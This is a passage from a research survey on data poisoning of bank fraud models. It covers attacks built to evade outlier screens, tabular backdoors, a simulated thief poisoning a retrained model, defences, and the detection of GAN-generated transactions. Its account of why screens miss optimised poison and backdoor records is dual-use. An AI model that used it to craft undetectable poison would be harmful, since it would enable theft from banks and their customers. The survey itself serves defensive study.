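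Coarser detectors summarise all the records with a given label in a few numbers, such as their centre, and remove any that lie too far from it. A small group of poisoned records hardly changes these numbers. If the poisoned records equal 3% of the genuine ones and all lie at distance r from the genuine centre, they move the centre by at most 0.03r/1.03, or about 3% of r. But because the limit for removal hardly moves, an attacker can predict it and use constrained optimisation, which here means searching for the most damaging records that stay within the limit.

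The table shows the model's error under whichever detector limited the attack most.

| Dataset | Training records | Fields | Error, clean data | Error, 3% poison and a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Images of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or not) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

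On the Enron data, about 124 poisoned emails added 21 percentage points of error. If training minimised the number of mistakes, an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add at most 0.03/0.97, or about 3 points, to the training error. The attack did far more damage because the model minimised a penalty with no upper limit, so a badly fitted record could count for much more than one mistake.

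These results are consistent with what the 51-record test showed. Koh and colleagues call the limit on distance from the centre "essential", because without it an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. When they tested one of the attacks, the nearest-neighbour detector and a detector that works much like principal component analysis each contributed almost nothing.

Principal component analysis is closely related to a linear autoencoder, so this is a bad sign for autoencoders. But none of the five was a neural autoencoder or an isolation forest, so the results don't establish how well those would do.

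It is also unclear which of the four datasets a bank's archive most resembles. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets were easier to attack because they have more fields and their two classes overlap more. The classes in fraud data also overlap, since careful frauds look like ordinary payments, but fraud datasets usually have tens or hundreds of fields, not the thousands found in the text datasets.

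The attacker in these tests had advantages a thief would lack, including the clean training data, the test data and the exact training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the training method or the penalty without telling the attacker, the attacks still worked against most of the detectors, but a detector that removes the records a trained model fits worst greatly reduced the damage. Keeping a fraud model's details secret may therefore help a little, especially alongside a detector like this one.

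Koh and colleagues found label flips much weaker than their own attacks, which were designed to evade the screen. This seems to conflict with the Spambase results, but Paudice and colleagues compared flips with poison that ignored the screen. Together, the two studies suggest that flips are a moderate threat to a screened model and that poison designed to evade the screen is a worse one.

Koh and colleagues doubt that even a perfect model of normal data would stop an attacker from skewing the data's statistics. Suppose Giulia has made 100 transfers averaging €90, with a standard deviation of €40, and someone adds ten false ones of €130. Each false transfer is only one standard deviation above her average, so a detector that scores one record at a time has no reason to flag it, but together the ten raise her average to €93.64.

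All these experiments except the one on insurance claims used linear models, whereas banks often use models made of decision trees. The leverage argument is weaker for trees, because a tree checks only which side of a split a value falls on. If it splits at €5,000, a false payment of €6,000 affects it almost the same way as one of €6 million. This limits the damage an extreme record can do, but it also removes the attacker's reason to use extreme records, which are the ones a screen is best at finding.

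### Isolation forests against small changes

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested isolation forests against poison with a size limit, using simulated medical and control problems instead of payments. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new decision rule would work, such as a rule for when to give a cancer patient chemotherapy. Small changes to 3–5% of the records made one such estimate wrong by more than 340%.

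They changed 5% of the records, each by a limited amount, and tested whether an isolation forest and the local outlier factor could find the altered records. They ran this test for attacks on two estimation methods, WDR and PDIS.

| Data and method attacked | Isolation forest: caught / false alarms | Local outlier factor: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, WDR | 100% / 26% | 2% / 5% |
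| Cancer, PDIS | 100% / 31% | 0% / 5% |
| HIV, WDR | 47% / 16% | 8% / 7% |
| HIV, PDIS | 17% / 17% | 32% / 7% |
| Grid navigation, WDR | 100% / 90% | 1% / 7% |
| Grid navigation, PDIS | 100% / 50% | 3% / 6% |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that the altered records are not easy to distinguish from the originals. This seems slightly too pessimistic for the cancer data. In the first row, the forest placed every altered record in roughly the top 30% of scores, far better than chance. It did much worse on the HIV data, where it was no better than random flagging against one of the two attacks. In the grid problem, it caught every altered record, mainly by flagging most of the data.

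Even the best of these results would be hard for a bank to use. If 100 of 100,000 records were poisoned, a forest with the rates in the first row would catch all 100 but also raise about 26,000 false alarms.

### Backdoors in tables

Most of these experiments are several years old. *CatBack* (2025) covers backdoors, a form of poisoning that has reached tabular data more recently. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a record contains a trigger, a pattern of values chosen by the attacker, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. The model learns this from poisoned training records that pair the trigger with that answer.

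The attack in *CatBack* relies on the conversion of categories into numbers. On two public tables, one of census data and one of forest types, an isolation forest caught none of the poisoned records, with a precision and recall of 0. DBSCAN, which treats records outside dense groups as outliers, did little better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.02.

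A recall of zero is worse than guessing, because flagging 5% of records at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones. Unless the forest flagged almost nothing, it must have scored the poisoned records as more ordinary than most genuine ones.

Repairing the model after training didn't work well either. On a third dataset, a defence that prunes a trained network left the trigger working in 66% of cases for one type of network and 75% for another.

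The leverage argument mostly doesn't apply to backdoors, because a trigger has to be consistent but not extreme. If few genuine records contain the trigger pattern, the poisoned ones provide nearly all the evidence about how to label it, so the model can learn the false rule without changing its other answers. The attacker must control the relevant fields, and usually the labels too. Someone who supplies a dataset or tampers with the archive has that control, but a thief with a stolen account has much less.

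### Harm to a few payments

An attacker who wants to damage the whole model faces the hardest trade-off between strength and detectability. Adding 10 percentage points of error on a million payments means changing the outcome for at least 100,000 of them, which requires a large shift in the model. A thief who wants the bank to accept one kind of payment needs to change the model's output only for payments of that kind. Koh and colleagues tested only attacks on the whole model, but they give the example of 50 poisoned records that cause an error on a single test case.

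Suppose a decision tree groups a certain kind of payment with 40 past records, 30 of them frauds. The tree gives new payments in this group a suspicion score of 30/40 = 0.75, above the bank's cut-off of 0.5. If someone adds 40 similar records labelled legitimate, the score falls to 30/80 = 0.375 and the bank accepts the next such payment. The added records make up 0.004% of an archive of one million, and they don't have to be extreme, because they only need to resemble existing records. If the rest of the tree stays the same, so does its accuracy on all other payments.

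Targeted poison may still look unusual if the bank measures something other than the fields. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied targeted attacks on image recognition using each image's gradient, which describes how the image would change the network's weights in the next step of training. Of 500 poisoned images, only 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the network learned from scratch. Early in training, the gradients of these images became isolated from those of the other images, even though these were not the images that the network fitted worst or was least sure about.

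Yang and colleagues made several leading attacks ineffective, with only a slight loss of accuracy, by removing images whose gradients were isolated from the rest during training. Whether this works on payment records is an open question. It would also need a different kind of screen, because gradients exist only while a model is training, and an isolation forest that checks the archive beforehand can't use them.

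These experiments don't account for the bank's current model, which can block payments a thief makes from a stolen account. In the decision-tree example, that model scores the 40 payments at 0.75, so the bank would stop them, and an investigator would probably label them as fraud. The thief can get false "legitimate" labels only for payments the model already accepts, and has to start with those and move towards the ones it rejects.

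## A test on real bank transfers

Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated a bank that retrains its fraud model on the payments it has accepted, and a thief who steals from the bank's customers for eight weeks. The bank's current model could block the thief's payments. They measured the losses with and without an autoencoder screen. This experiment appears to be the closest thing to a direct test of such a screen against poisoned bank records.

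### The bank, the thief and the customers

All the transfers came from one Italian bank. The older set contained 583,920 transfers by 53,823 customers, made between December 2012 and September 2013. The newer set contained 470,950 transfers by 58,504 customers, made between October 2014 and February 2015. Experts had inspected both sets by hand, and both contained only legitimate transfers.

A fraud model needs frauds to learn from, so Paladini and colleagues added artificial ones, using a procedure that banking experts had validated. Frauds then made up about 1% of the records. The newer set also included some real frauds from a file of 627 transfers, so at least 87% of its 4,817 frauds were artificial.

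The simulated bank tried six fraud models in turn on the newer set. Two were linear (logistic regression and an SVM), two were built from decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest), one was a small neural network, and one combined the random forest with an autoencoder. In a test on the last two months of data, each model caught more than 90% of the ordinary frauds, but only 12–21% of the payments it flagged were frauds. Paladini and colleagues accepted so many false alarms because they counted a missed fraud as far more costly than a false alarm.

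In each simulation the thief had access to the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers. If the model flagged one of the thief's transfers, the bank blocked the account and the thief could take nothing more from that customer. If the model accepted it, the thief got the money and the record entered the training data as "legitimate". The bank retrained the model every week or every two weeks. The schedule usually made little difference, so the figures below are for two-week retraining, each averaged over three runs.

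The thief had one of three levels of knowledge about the fraud model. In the black-box case, the thief knew nothing. In the gray-box case, the thief knew which fields the model used and when the bank retrained it. In the white-box case, the thief had an exact copy of the model.

Even the uninformed thief could see the victims' past transfers and practise on the older set of real transfers from the same bank. *FRAUD-RLA* criticises earlier banking studies for assuming that a thief can see victims' past transfers. Paladini and colleagues concede that a real thief would struggle to get such data, because banks don't publish it.

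### Why the thief's transfers look ordinary

Carminati and colleagues had already shown that thieves who imitate their victims can evade a bank's checks. Paladini and colleagues also used imitation for poisoning. Their thief picked amounts and times that fitted each victim's habits, and the bank mislabeled each transfer by accepting it. Paladini and colleagues therefore expected from the start that a screen for outliers would fail.

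But the imitation is incomplete, because the recipient's account is new to the customer, and often the connection is too. Of the 20 fields the fraud models had in common, 12 described the customer's earlier payments to the same recipient account. Still, genuine customers often pay someone new, so this difference alone doesn't make a record an outlier.

### Losses without an added defence

The uninformed thief stole between €41,995 and €349,876 in eight weeks, depending on the fraud model and on how cautiously the thief acted. The models eventually protected 54–91% of the victims, but often only after the thief had taken money from them.

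The fully informed thief stole up to €1,029,231, and no model detected any of the frauds. This follows from the design of the experiment, because a thief with an exact copy of the model can check every transfer in advance and send only the ones it accepts. Paladini and colleagues assumed this as a worst case and say it is hardly achievable in practice.

Losses depended heavily on the choice of fraud model. Against an uninformed thief, the random forest lost about €55,000 on average and its combination with an autoencoder about €53,000, while the other four models lost between €187,000 and €291,000. These two models also wrongly flagged more genuine payments (7% and 9%, against 4–5% for the others), so part of their advantage may come from flagging more payments overall. Adding the autoencoder seems to have helped little against this thief. It made a larger difference against a partly informed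 one, where the combined model lost €57,000 and the random forest alone €81,000, though the combined model again raised more false alarms.

The reported rates imply that the uninformed thief got only about 55 to 113 poisoned records into a dataset of 475,767, or 0.01–0.02%. Most of the poisoning papers discussed earlier assume 10–30%. The bank also gave recent records more weight, so a record half a year old counted about 37% as much as a new one.

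The experiment doesn't show how much those records changed the fraud model, so it doesn't settle Lunghi and colleagues' doubt that fraudsters could inject enough transactions to affect training. Any fraudulent transfer that the model accepts is a loss, whether or not the bank later trains on it. An accepted transfer also changes the customer's history, so the next payment to that account no longer goes to a new recipient, even if the bank hasn't retrained the model. The simulated thief was designed to attempt larger thefts over time, so rising losses would not by themselves show that the model was getting worse.

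Paladini and colleagues did not test the attack with the accepted frauds kept out of the bank's training data, so their results cannot separate these effects. The study shows that this kind of attack can be expensive for a bank, but not how much of the expense is due to poisoning.

### What the two screens changed

Paladini and colleagues followed the approach of *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* for their screens. They tried an autoencoder and one-time sampling, a nearest-neighbour method that saves time by comparing each record with a small random sample instead of the whole archive.

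The table shows the average amount that an uninformed thief stole and how each defence changed it. The last column shows Paladini and colleagues' own defence, which trains the fraud model on labelled imitation frauds.

| Fraud model | Stolen, no added defence | Autoencoder screen | Nearest-neighbour screen | Labelled imitation frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with autoencoder | €53,000 | +17% | +7% | −6% |
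| Random forest | €55,000 | +46% | +25% | −93% |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | −5% | +30% | −99% |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | +13% | −3% | −75% |
| Neural network | €267,000 | −15% | +11% | −57% |
| SVM | €291,000 | −19% | +11% | −91% |
| All six added together | €1,108,000 | −3% | +12% | −77% |

The autoencoder reduced losses for three models and increased them for the other three. Paladini and colleagues conclude that neither screen helped consistently, and attribute the variation to which customers the thief happened to attack.

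Their explanation is plausible. The 46% increase for the random forest amounts to about €25,000 across 30 victims, so a few customers who make unusually large transfers could account for it. The averages also varied a lot for no obvious reason when there was no screen. With XGBoost, for example, the partly informed thief stole 15% less than the uninformed one, although having more information should not reduce the amount stolen.

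The results were similar at all three levels of knowledge. Two screens, six models and three levels give 36 comparisons with the undefended bank. Losses fell in 18 and rose in 18, about what you would expect if the screens did nothing.

*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) provides separate evidence that the choice of victims matters. It studied more than three million purchases by over 500,000 customers of an online shop, inserted artificial frauds into customers' histories, and found that autoencoder detectors protected some customers much better than others. When the details of the frauds were random, a simulated thief who targeted the customers with the weakest predicted protection stole 166% more than one who picked customers at random. The difference was 30% when the frauds were designed to evade the detector. Random groups of 30 customers would differ less than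 this because they aren't chosen for weak protection, but they could still differ enough to obscure a small effect.

The autoencoder helped most against the partly informed thief, where it reduced losses for five of the six models, by as much as 32% for the random forest, and by 8% in total across all six. With a fully informed thief, total losses rose by 6%. Paladini and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so a small benefit or a small harm is possible. A large benefit seems unlikely, at least for this bank and this thief.

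The amount stolen is also an indirect measure of how well a screen works. A screen checks stored records before retraining, so it can't recover money from transfers the bank has already accepted, and even a perfect screen might have left much of the loss in place. Paladini and colleagues don't report how many poisoned records either screen flagged, so the autoencoder may have caught some without a visible effect on the losses. A bank testing its own screen should measure both the amount stolen and how many poisoned records the screen flags.

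### Training on labelled imitations

The defence in the last column prepares the fraud model for poisoned records, so that the bank accepts fewer of them to begin with, rather than trying to find them. The bank takes genuine transfers at random, keeps the amount and time, and changes the fields that a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the connection. Giulia's €180 payment to her plumber on a Tuesday evening might become a €180 payment on the same evening to an unknown account in Spain, from a device she has never used.

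The bank then runs these artificial frauds through its current model, keeps only those the model wrongly accepts, labels them as fraud and trains the model again. It repeats this at every retraining.

The defence reduced average losses in all 18 combinations of fraud model and thief's knowledge level, whereas the screens did so in only half of theirs. Against an uninformed thief, average losses fell by 6% to 99%, depending on the fraud model. Against a fully informed thief, they fell by 24% to 76%. In one run with XGBoost, even a thief with an exact copy of the model found no transfer that the model would accept.

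Much of the gain came from faster detection. With XGBoost and an uninformed thief, the median time before the model detected a fraud fell from about 11 days to 3. The bank retrained every 14 days, so it now caught most of these frauds before training on them. The number of false records that got into the data fell from about 100 to 3.

### Why labels help

Using labelled frauds can work where an anomaly score fails. Suppose an archive of 100,000 transfers contains 1,000 genuine ones sent to a new recipient from an unfamiliar connection. Some customers were on holiday, and others had just bought a new phone. Another 60 transfers with the same pattern are known frauds.

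A detector that ignores labels encounters a pattern that occurs in about 1% of the archive. Many other patterns are just as rare, such as payments at 5 a.m. or unusually large tax bills, and nearly all of them are harmless. The detector has no way to distinguish the rare pattern that matters from the rest. Flagging them all would overwhelm the bank with false alarms.

A fraud model that groups these 1,060 transfers together gives the next one a suspicion score of 60/1,060, or 0.06. If the bank adds 1,500 artificial frauds with the same pattern, the score rises to 1,560/2,560, or 0.61. This is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the model flags the next such transfer. The bank's experts know that a thief needs a different recipient, and the labelled examples add that knowledge to the model.

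The drawback in this example is that the model will now also flag genuine holidaymakers, unless some other field separates them from thieves. In the experiment, false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. At those rates, a model that had wrongly flagged 5% of genuine payments would now flag between 5.7% and 9.1% of them.

The artificial frauds have to resemble the real attack. Paladini and colleagues also tested the neural network with standard adversarial training, a technique from image recognition that shifts every field slightly in the direction that most confuses the model. Compared with the undefended network, an uninformed thief stole 13% more, a partly informed thief 4% less and a fully informed thief 6% less. The researchers' explanation is that these small shifts probably look quite different from the changes a thief's transfers make to the aggregated features.

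The defence also had weaknesses. When applied to the random forest combined with an autoencoder, it reduced an uninformed thief's average takings by only 6%, and increased them by 32% when the thief acted most cautiously. It was better at stopping a thief's first transfers than later ones, because once a fraud got through, the bank trained the model on it, and the model then treated that thief's behaviour as more normal.

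### How far the results reach

A real bank should expect less benefit from labelled imitations than this comparison shows. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, and built both on the same assumption about which fields a thief can imitate. They also chose how many artificial frauds to add by testing each model on frauds from their own simulated attack, whereas a bank can't tune its defence on frauds from a thief it hasn't yet encountered.

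For simplicity, the artificial frauds imitated only thieves who log in from their own devices. Malware that redirects a payment from Giulia's computer changes only the recipient, so a model trained on these examples might be worse at detecting it.

The thief also did not adapt to the defence. The fully informed thief had a copy of the strengthened model but kept using the same method of imitation, and found fewer transfers that worked. Paladini and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future research. Until someone tests them, the reductions of 24–76% are best read as results against this particular thief.

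The data are also limited because they come from one bank, are more than ten years old and contain mostly artificial frauds. The thief practised on the same bank's transfers, so the experiment may overstate how well an outsider could do. It may also overstate losses, since the simulated customers never complained about missing money.

Paladini and colleagues did not test an isolation forest. It would probably not do much better than the autoencoder, because neither method uses labels. A field that separates new recipients from known ones might help, but the forest would then also flag legitimate first payments, such as Giulia's to her plumber.

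They also did not test deep models that read a customer's payments as a sequence, which they suggest might do better. Doytshman and colleagues tested one such model, an autoencoder that reads ten purchases at a time and flags breaks in the pattern. It missed 92–98% of the frauds designed to evade it, which suggests that reading payments in order is not enough to expose a careful imitation. The test measured only evasion, and the simulated thief practised on a detector of the same general design, so it is weak evidence of how sequence models would cope with poisoned training data.

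### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the autoencoder test on another bank's data. The nearest follow-up is a July 2025 benchmark from the Politecnico di Milano, which compared six defences against two kinds of poisoning attack. It also used real transfers from an Italian bank, and no defence was best throughout.

Against one attack, the best defence was a strengthened neural network, which reduced the amount stolen by 28% on average. Against the other, a different defence reduced it by 96% when the thief was uninformed and almost 100% when the thief was partly informed, but only 13% when the thief was fully informed. A bank that tested its defences against only one attack could easily choose the wrong defence. The drop to 13% suggests that a defence that stops nearly all theft by a thief with limited knowledge may become much less effective if its details leak.

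Screens can also make a model less accurate. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested defences for models that predict a number, such as a price, instead of a label. When the researchers made the poison as hard to detect as possible, most of the defences left the model with larger errors than no defence at all. One likely reason is that a defence that can't find the poison still removes or discounts genuine records that the model could have learned from. The experiments didn't involve bank payments, but they make it more plausible that some of the increases in the Milan results were real.

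Two other studies from 2026 concern evasion, not poisoning, but they are relevant to whether labelled examples are the better defence. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on four public financial datasets. Of those defences, adversarial training was the strongest. A simpler defence, which cut back any value more than three standard deviations from the average, was unreliable.

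The training examples may explain why adversarial training did poorly in Milan but not here. Zeng and colleagues trained their models on the same kind of altered record that they later used in the attack, whereas the standard version in Milan used changes that a thief's transfers wouldn't produce. Both studies fit the idea that labelled examples help when they resemble the attack.

Zeng and colleagues also show that the results of a simulated attack depend heavily on whether it follows the rules of real records. On a set of loan applications, they first let the attack change fields freely, then discarded impossible results, such as instalments that didn't match the loan. On average, fewer than four of the remaining records fooled the model. When the attack had to follow the rules from the start and could change only the fields that a borrower controls, about 2,800 records fooled it. A defence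 can therefore look almost perfect because the test attack was unrealistic. Paladini and colleagues avoided much of this problem by limiting their simulated thief to possible transfers and having the bank compute the aggregated features.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of labelled examples. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, they argue that adversarial training and added artificial data protect a model only against records similar to those it was trained on, while fraudsters can change many fields as much as their resources allow. They instead try to make imitation unprofitable by using two models. One uses the fields in the normal way, and the other uses a small selection chosen partly at random, with the odds set to minimise what fraudsters gain from falsifying any field. If the two models disagree, someone may have falsified the record. For example, a thief who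 has spent months making an account look old gains nothing if the second model does not use the account's age.

Tan and colleagues tested this on real falsified transactions from a large online payment company, where a wave of attacks in January 2023 doubled the loss rate for the month. Their system outperformed standard adversarial training and raised the F1 score by 67.5% on average over two months. They did not test it on a model that had already been trained on false records. Their criticism still applies to the Milan defence, because its artificial frauds describe only one way of imitating a customer. If a thief finds another way, the model may not have been trained on any examples of it.

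## Can generated transactions be told from real ones?

The artificial frauds in the Milan defence were genuine transfers with a few fields changed. A generative model can instead learn from a table of real payments and produce whole new records, which someone could put into a dataset that a bank buys. These records are hard to detect because the generator is trained to make them look ordinary. Generators do make mistakes, but many appear only when several records are compared.

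### How a GAN makes records

A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a record G(z). The discriminator receives both real and generated records, and for each record x it outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training uses one quantity for both networks:

V = average of ln D(x) over real records + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated records

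Each training step adjusts the discriminator to raise V or the generator to lower it.

If a kind of record makes up a share p of the real data and a share q of the generated data, the discriminator's best output for it is p/(p + q). Suppose small evening payments are 40% of the real records but only 10% of the generated ones, while 4 a.m. payments are 1% and 9%. The best outputs are 0.8 for evening payments and 0.1 for 4 a.m. ones. A generated evening payment contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61 to the second average, and a 4 a.m. payment contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11. The generator can therefore lower V by making more evening payments and fewer 4 a.m. ones. In theory, this continues until p equals q for every kind of record. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for everything, and V is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39.

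Payment tables cause problems for this basic design. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version called CTGAN to deal with them. One problem is that amounts often cluster around several typical values. In the eight real datasets the paper examined, 57 of the 123 numerical columns had more than one peak. The small firm, for example, has supplier payments under €500 and a payroll of around €40,000. If its amounts run from €0 to €44,000 and the bank scales them to between −1 and 1, supplier payments of €200 and €400 end up only 0.009 apart, so the network can hardly learn the difference.

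CTGAN fits a separate bell curve to each peak. It then represents each amount by its curve and its distance from that curve's centre, divided by four standard deviations. If the supplier curve has a centre of €300 and a standard deviation of €50, the payments of €200 and €400 become −0.5 and 0.5. A payroll transfer of €41,000 becomes 0.125 if its curve has a centre of €40,000 and a standard deviation of €2,000.

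Rare categories are the other main problem. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns that Xu and colleagues counted, one value accounted for more than 90% of the rows. If 1% of transfers go abroad and the generator never produces one, the table changes so little that the discriminator is unlikely to detect the omission. CTGAN therefore specifies a category for the generator to produce during training and penalises it when the record doesn't match. It picks a categorical field at random, then picks a value with a probability proportional to the logarithm of that value's count. With 99,000 domestic transfers and 1,000 foreign ones, the logarithms are 11.5 and 6.9, so when CTGAN picks that field, it specifies a foreign transfer 38% of the time instead of 1%. After training, it picks values according to their real frequencies.

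CTGAN also replaces the discriminator with a critic, which gives each record a score instead of a probability. Training widens the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated records, but limits how sharply the score can change between similar records. Suppose every real payment is €90 and every generated one is €60. An ordinary discriminator soon separates them perfectly and then gives the generator little guidance. If the critic's score can rise by at most 1 per euro, training produces a gap of 30, which shrinks steadily as the generated amounts move towards €90.

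Newer generators include TVAE, also from Xu and colleagues, which decodes random middle-layer values into records. Diffusion models such as TabDDPM add random noise to real records in small steps and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a record. TabSyn applies the same process to an autoencoder's middle-layer values instead of the records themselves. GReaT writes each row as a sentence and trains a language model to write more such sentences.

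### Why good copies pass an anomaly detector

If generated records had exactly the same distribution as real ones, no score based on a single record could separate them. A threshold that flagged 1% of real payments would also flag 1% of generated ones. In an archive of 100,000 records, 100 of them generated, it would on average catch one generated record and raise 999 false alarms.

Actual generators fall short of this, but their training pushes them to produce records similar to the most common real ones, where both detectors give low scores. In the earlier example of six payments of €10, €12, €14, €16, €18 and €100, if a generator adds a payment of €15, its expected depth in an isolation forest is 4.70. This is the greatest depth of the seven, so the forest ranks the only false record as the most normal. Similarly, a generator that has learned how Giulia's transfers relate to her weekly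 totals will produce pairs such as (1.2, 1.2), which her autoencoder rebuilds perfectly.

Generated records may look more ordinary than real ones, because real customers sometimes do strange things that a generator may rarely reproduce. In that case, an anomaly screen removes a larger share of the real records than of the generated ones.

### What generators get wrong

Generated transactions can break accounting identities, such as the rule that the balance before a payment minus the amount paid must equal the balance after it. A generator that only approximates these three numbers can easily break this rule, for example by producing a balance of €1,000, a payment of €180 and a new balance of €835 instead of €820. An isolation forest is unlikely to flag this record, because it splits on one field at a time and €835 is an ordinary balance. If balances have a standard deviation of €1,500, the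 €15 error is only 0.01 standard deviations, which is probably too small for an autoencoder to detect. A one-line rule that checks the subtraction catches the error every time.

Missing rare values can be detected only by checking the file as a whole, not row by row. Suppose 0.1% of a bank's transfers go to Norway, and a supplier's file of 10,000 transfers contains none. If the file were a fair sample of similar payments, the chance of this would be about 1 in 22,000. But this test works only if most of the file is generated. If 1,000 generated rows without Norway are mixed into 99,000 real ones, the expected number of Norwegian transfers falls from 100 to 99, which is too small a drop to notice.

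Generators sometimes memorise their training data and produce near copies of genuine records. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes how this can happen in all the main types of generator, including language models, which may memorise rare combinations of values. A near copy of a genuine payment looks as normal as the original, so a row-by-row detector has no basis for flagging it. Measuring the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour can find near copies, but it will also pick out genuine repeat payments, such as rent paid every month in the same amount to the same account.

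**Weak links between records.** CTGAN draws each row independently. It may produce rent payments of the right size on the right day, yet give one customer a different landlord every month. A bank could detect this by comparing the rate of repeat payments to the same recipient in the suspect file with the rate in its own data. *Hierarchical Conditional Tabular GAN for Multi-Tabular Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) extends CTGAN to linked tables and keeps the references between them valid. In a bank's data, every transfer would then belong to an existing customer, but that customer's payments might still not form a believable history.

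CTGAN can also miss patterns within a row. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that CTGAN has difficulty with relations among several fields because it conditions on only one category at a time.

**Impossible sequences**

Suppose a bank buys a dataset whose supplier has already computed the aggregated features. The dataset includes three transfers from one customer to the same plumber in one week.

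| Time | Amount | Total for the past 7 days, including this payment | Earlier payments to this recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 18:20 | €90 | €180 | 3 |
| Wednesday, 19:05 | €85 | €170 | 0 |
| Friday, 18:45 | €95 | €190 | 2 |

If this customer has Giulia's habits, every row looks normal. The amounts are close to €90, the transactions take place in the evening, and each weekly total is exactly twice the amount. Her autoencoder therefore rebuilds all three amounts and totals without error, and no amount exceeds her limit of €210.

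The rows contradict one another. The number of earlier payments should rise from 3 to 4 and then 5, but it falls to 0. By Friday, the customer has sent at least €270 in the past seven days, not €190. Wednesday's total is also too low, because Monday's and Wednesday's payments add up to €175. A bank can find these errors by sorting the records by customer and time, recomputing the features and comparing them with the supplied values.

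The table below shows which checks would probably find each flaw.

| Flaw | Row-by-row detector | Rule | Test on the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances that don't add up | Only if the error is large | Yes | Yes, if it checks the sums |
| Missing rare values | No | Yes, with a list of expected values | Yes, if most of the file is generated |
| Near copies | No | Exact copies only | Yes, with false alarms |
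| Weak links between a customer's records | No | Some of them | Yes, if it groups rows by customer |
| Impossible sequence | No | Yes, if it compares consecutive records | Yes, if it groups rows by customer |

Each of these flaws can be fixed. For example, a generator can calculate the last balance by subtraction, and the rule will then find no error. Passing every test in the table is therefore weak evidence that a file is genuine.

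### Classifiers that separate real from synthetic rows

An isolation forest scores how unusual a record is. A classifier can instead learn the traces that a particular generator leaves, if examples of that generator's output are available. The usual method, the classifier two-sample test, is to label and mix real and synthetic rows, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means that the classifier can't distinguish real rows from synthetic ones.

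A classifier can detect synthetic transactions even when every synthetic row looks normal. If real customers mostly pay round sums and a generator produces amounts such as €89.37, the classifier can learn to use the cents to distinguish them. An isolation forest is unlikely to flag €89.37 because it lies in the middle of the range.

Kindji, Fromont and colleagues tested several classifiers on 14 public tables, on subjects from bank marketing to particle physics, and on synthetic versions of each table made with four carefully tuned generators (*Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, 2025). They later built a detector that worked better on tables that were not in its training data (*Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, 2025).

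| Test | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tables, TVAE | 0.92 | 83% |
| Familiar tables, CTGAN | 0.86 | 77% |
| Familiar tables, TabSyn | 0.87 | 76% |
| Familiar tables, TabDDPM | 0.86 | 74% |
| Familiar tables, all four generators mixed | 0.77 | 69% |
| Unseen tables, all four mixed | 0.60 | 52% |
| Unseen tables, all four mixed, later detector | 0.69 | 66% |

On familiar tables, the classifiers found a clear difference between real and synthetic rows, but their performance depended heavily on how the data were encoded. Against TabSyn, a simple linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 when it read each row as text, but only 0.52 when it received scaled numbers and category codes. The text may have preserved clues that scaling removes, such as the way a number is written. A bank that standardises its fields before screening could lose the same clues.

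On unseen tables, most of the early detectors were no better than guessing. The later detector reads each field's name and value separately, then combines them regardless of column order. Training penalizes it for learning features that identify the table. Without this penalty, its accuracy was 59% instead of 66%. When Kindji and colleagues trained it on one subject area, such as finance, and tested it on another, its AUROC was about 0.5. Hiding the column names and adding noise to the synthetic training rows raised this to 0.55 at best.

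A bank, by contrast, knows its own table well but doesn't know which generator an attacker might use. Kindji, Rojas Barahona and colleagues (2024) describe a separate test with familiar tables and unknown generators in *Cross-table Synthetic Tabular Data Detection*, but didn't run it. The later papers also used the same four generators in training and testing. The figures for familiar tables are therefore probably too optimistic for a bank, and those for unseen tables measure the difficulty of handling a new table, which isn't the bank's problem.

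Even the best result, 83% accuracy on a balanced test, would produce too many false alarms in practice. If the errors are split evenly between real and synthetic rows, the classifier wrongly flags 17% of real rows. In an archive of 100,000 records with 100 synthetic ones, it would catch 83 of the synthetic records and raise about 17,000 false alarms.

The same classifier could be much more useful for judging a whole file. Suppose it labels 60% of synthetic rows and 40% of real rows as synthetic, which is poor performance on single records. In a file of 1,000 rows, it would flag about 400 if the file were real and 600 if it were synthetic, with a standard deviation of about 15 in both cases, so the bank could easily tell the two apart. But if only 10 of the 1,000 rows were synthetic, the expected number would rise from 400 to 402, which is well within normal variation. Whole-file tests are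 therefore poor at exposing a few false records in a real dataset.

Kindji and colleagues acknowledge that their row-by-row approach can miss flaws in data where order matters. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) instead converts each whole table into a list of numbers and trains classifiers on those lists. If each customer's history were one table, such a classifier might detect the plumber payments, although a rule would be more reliable.

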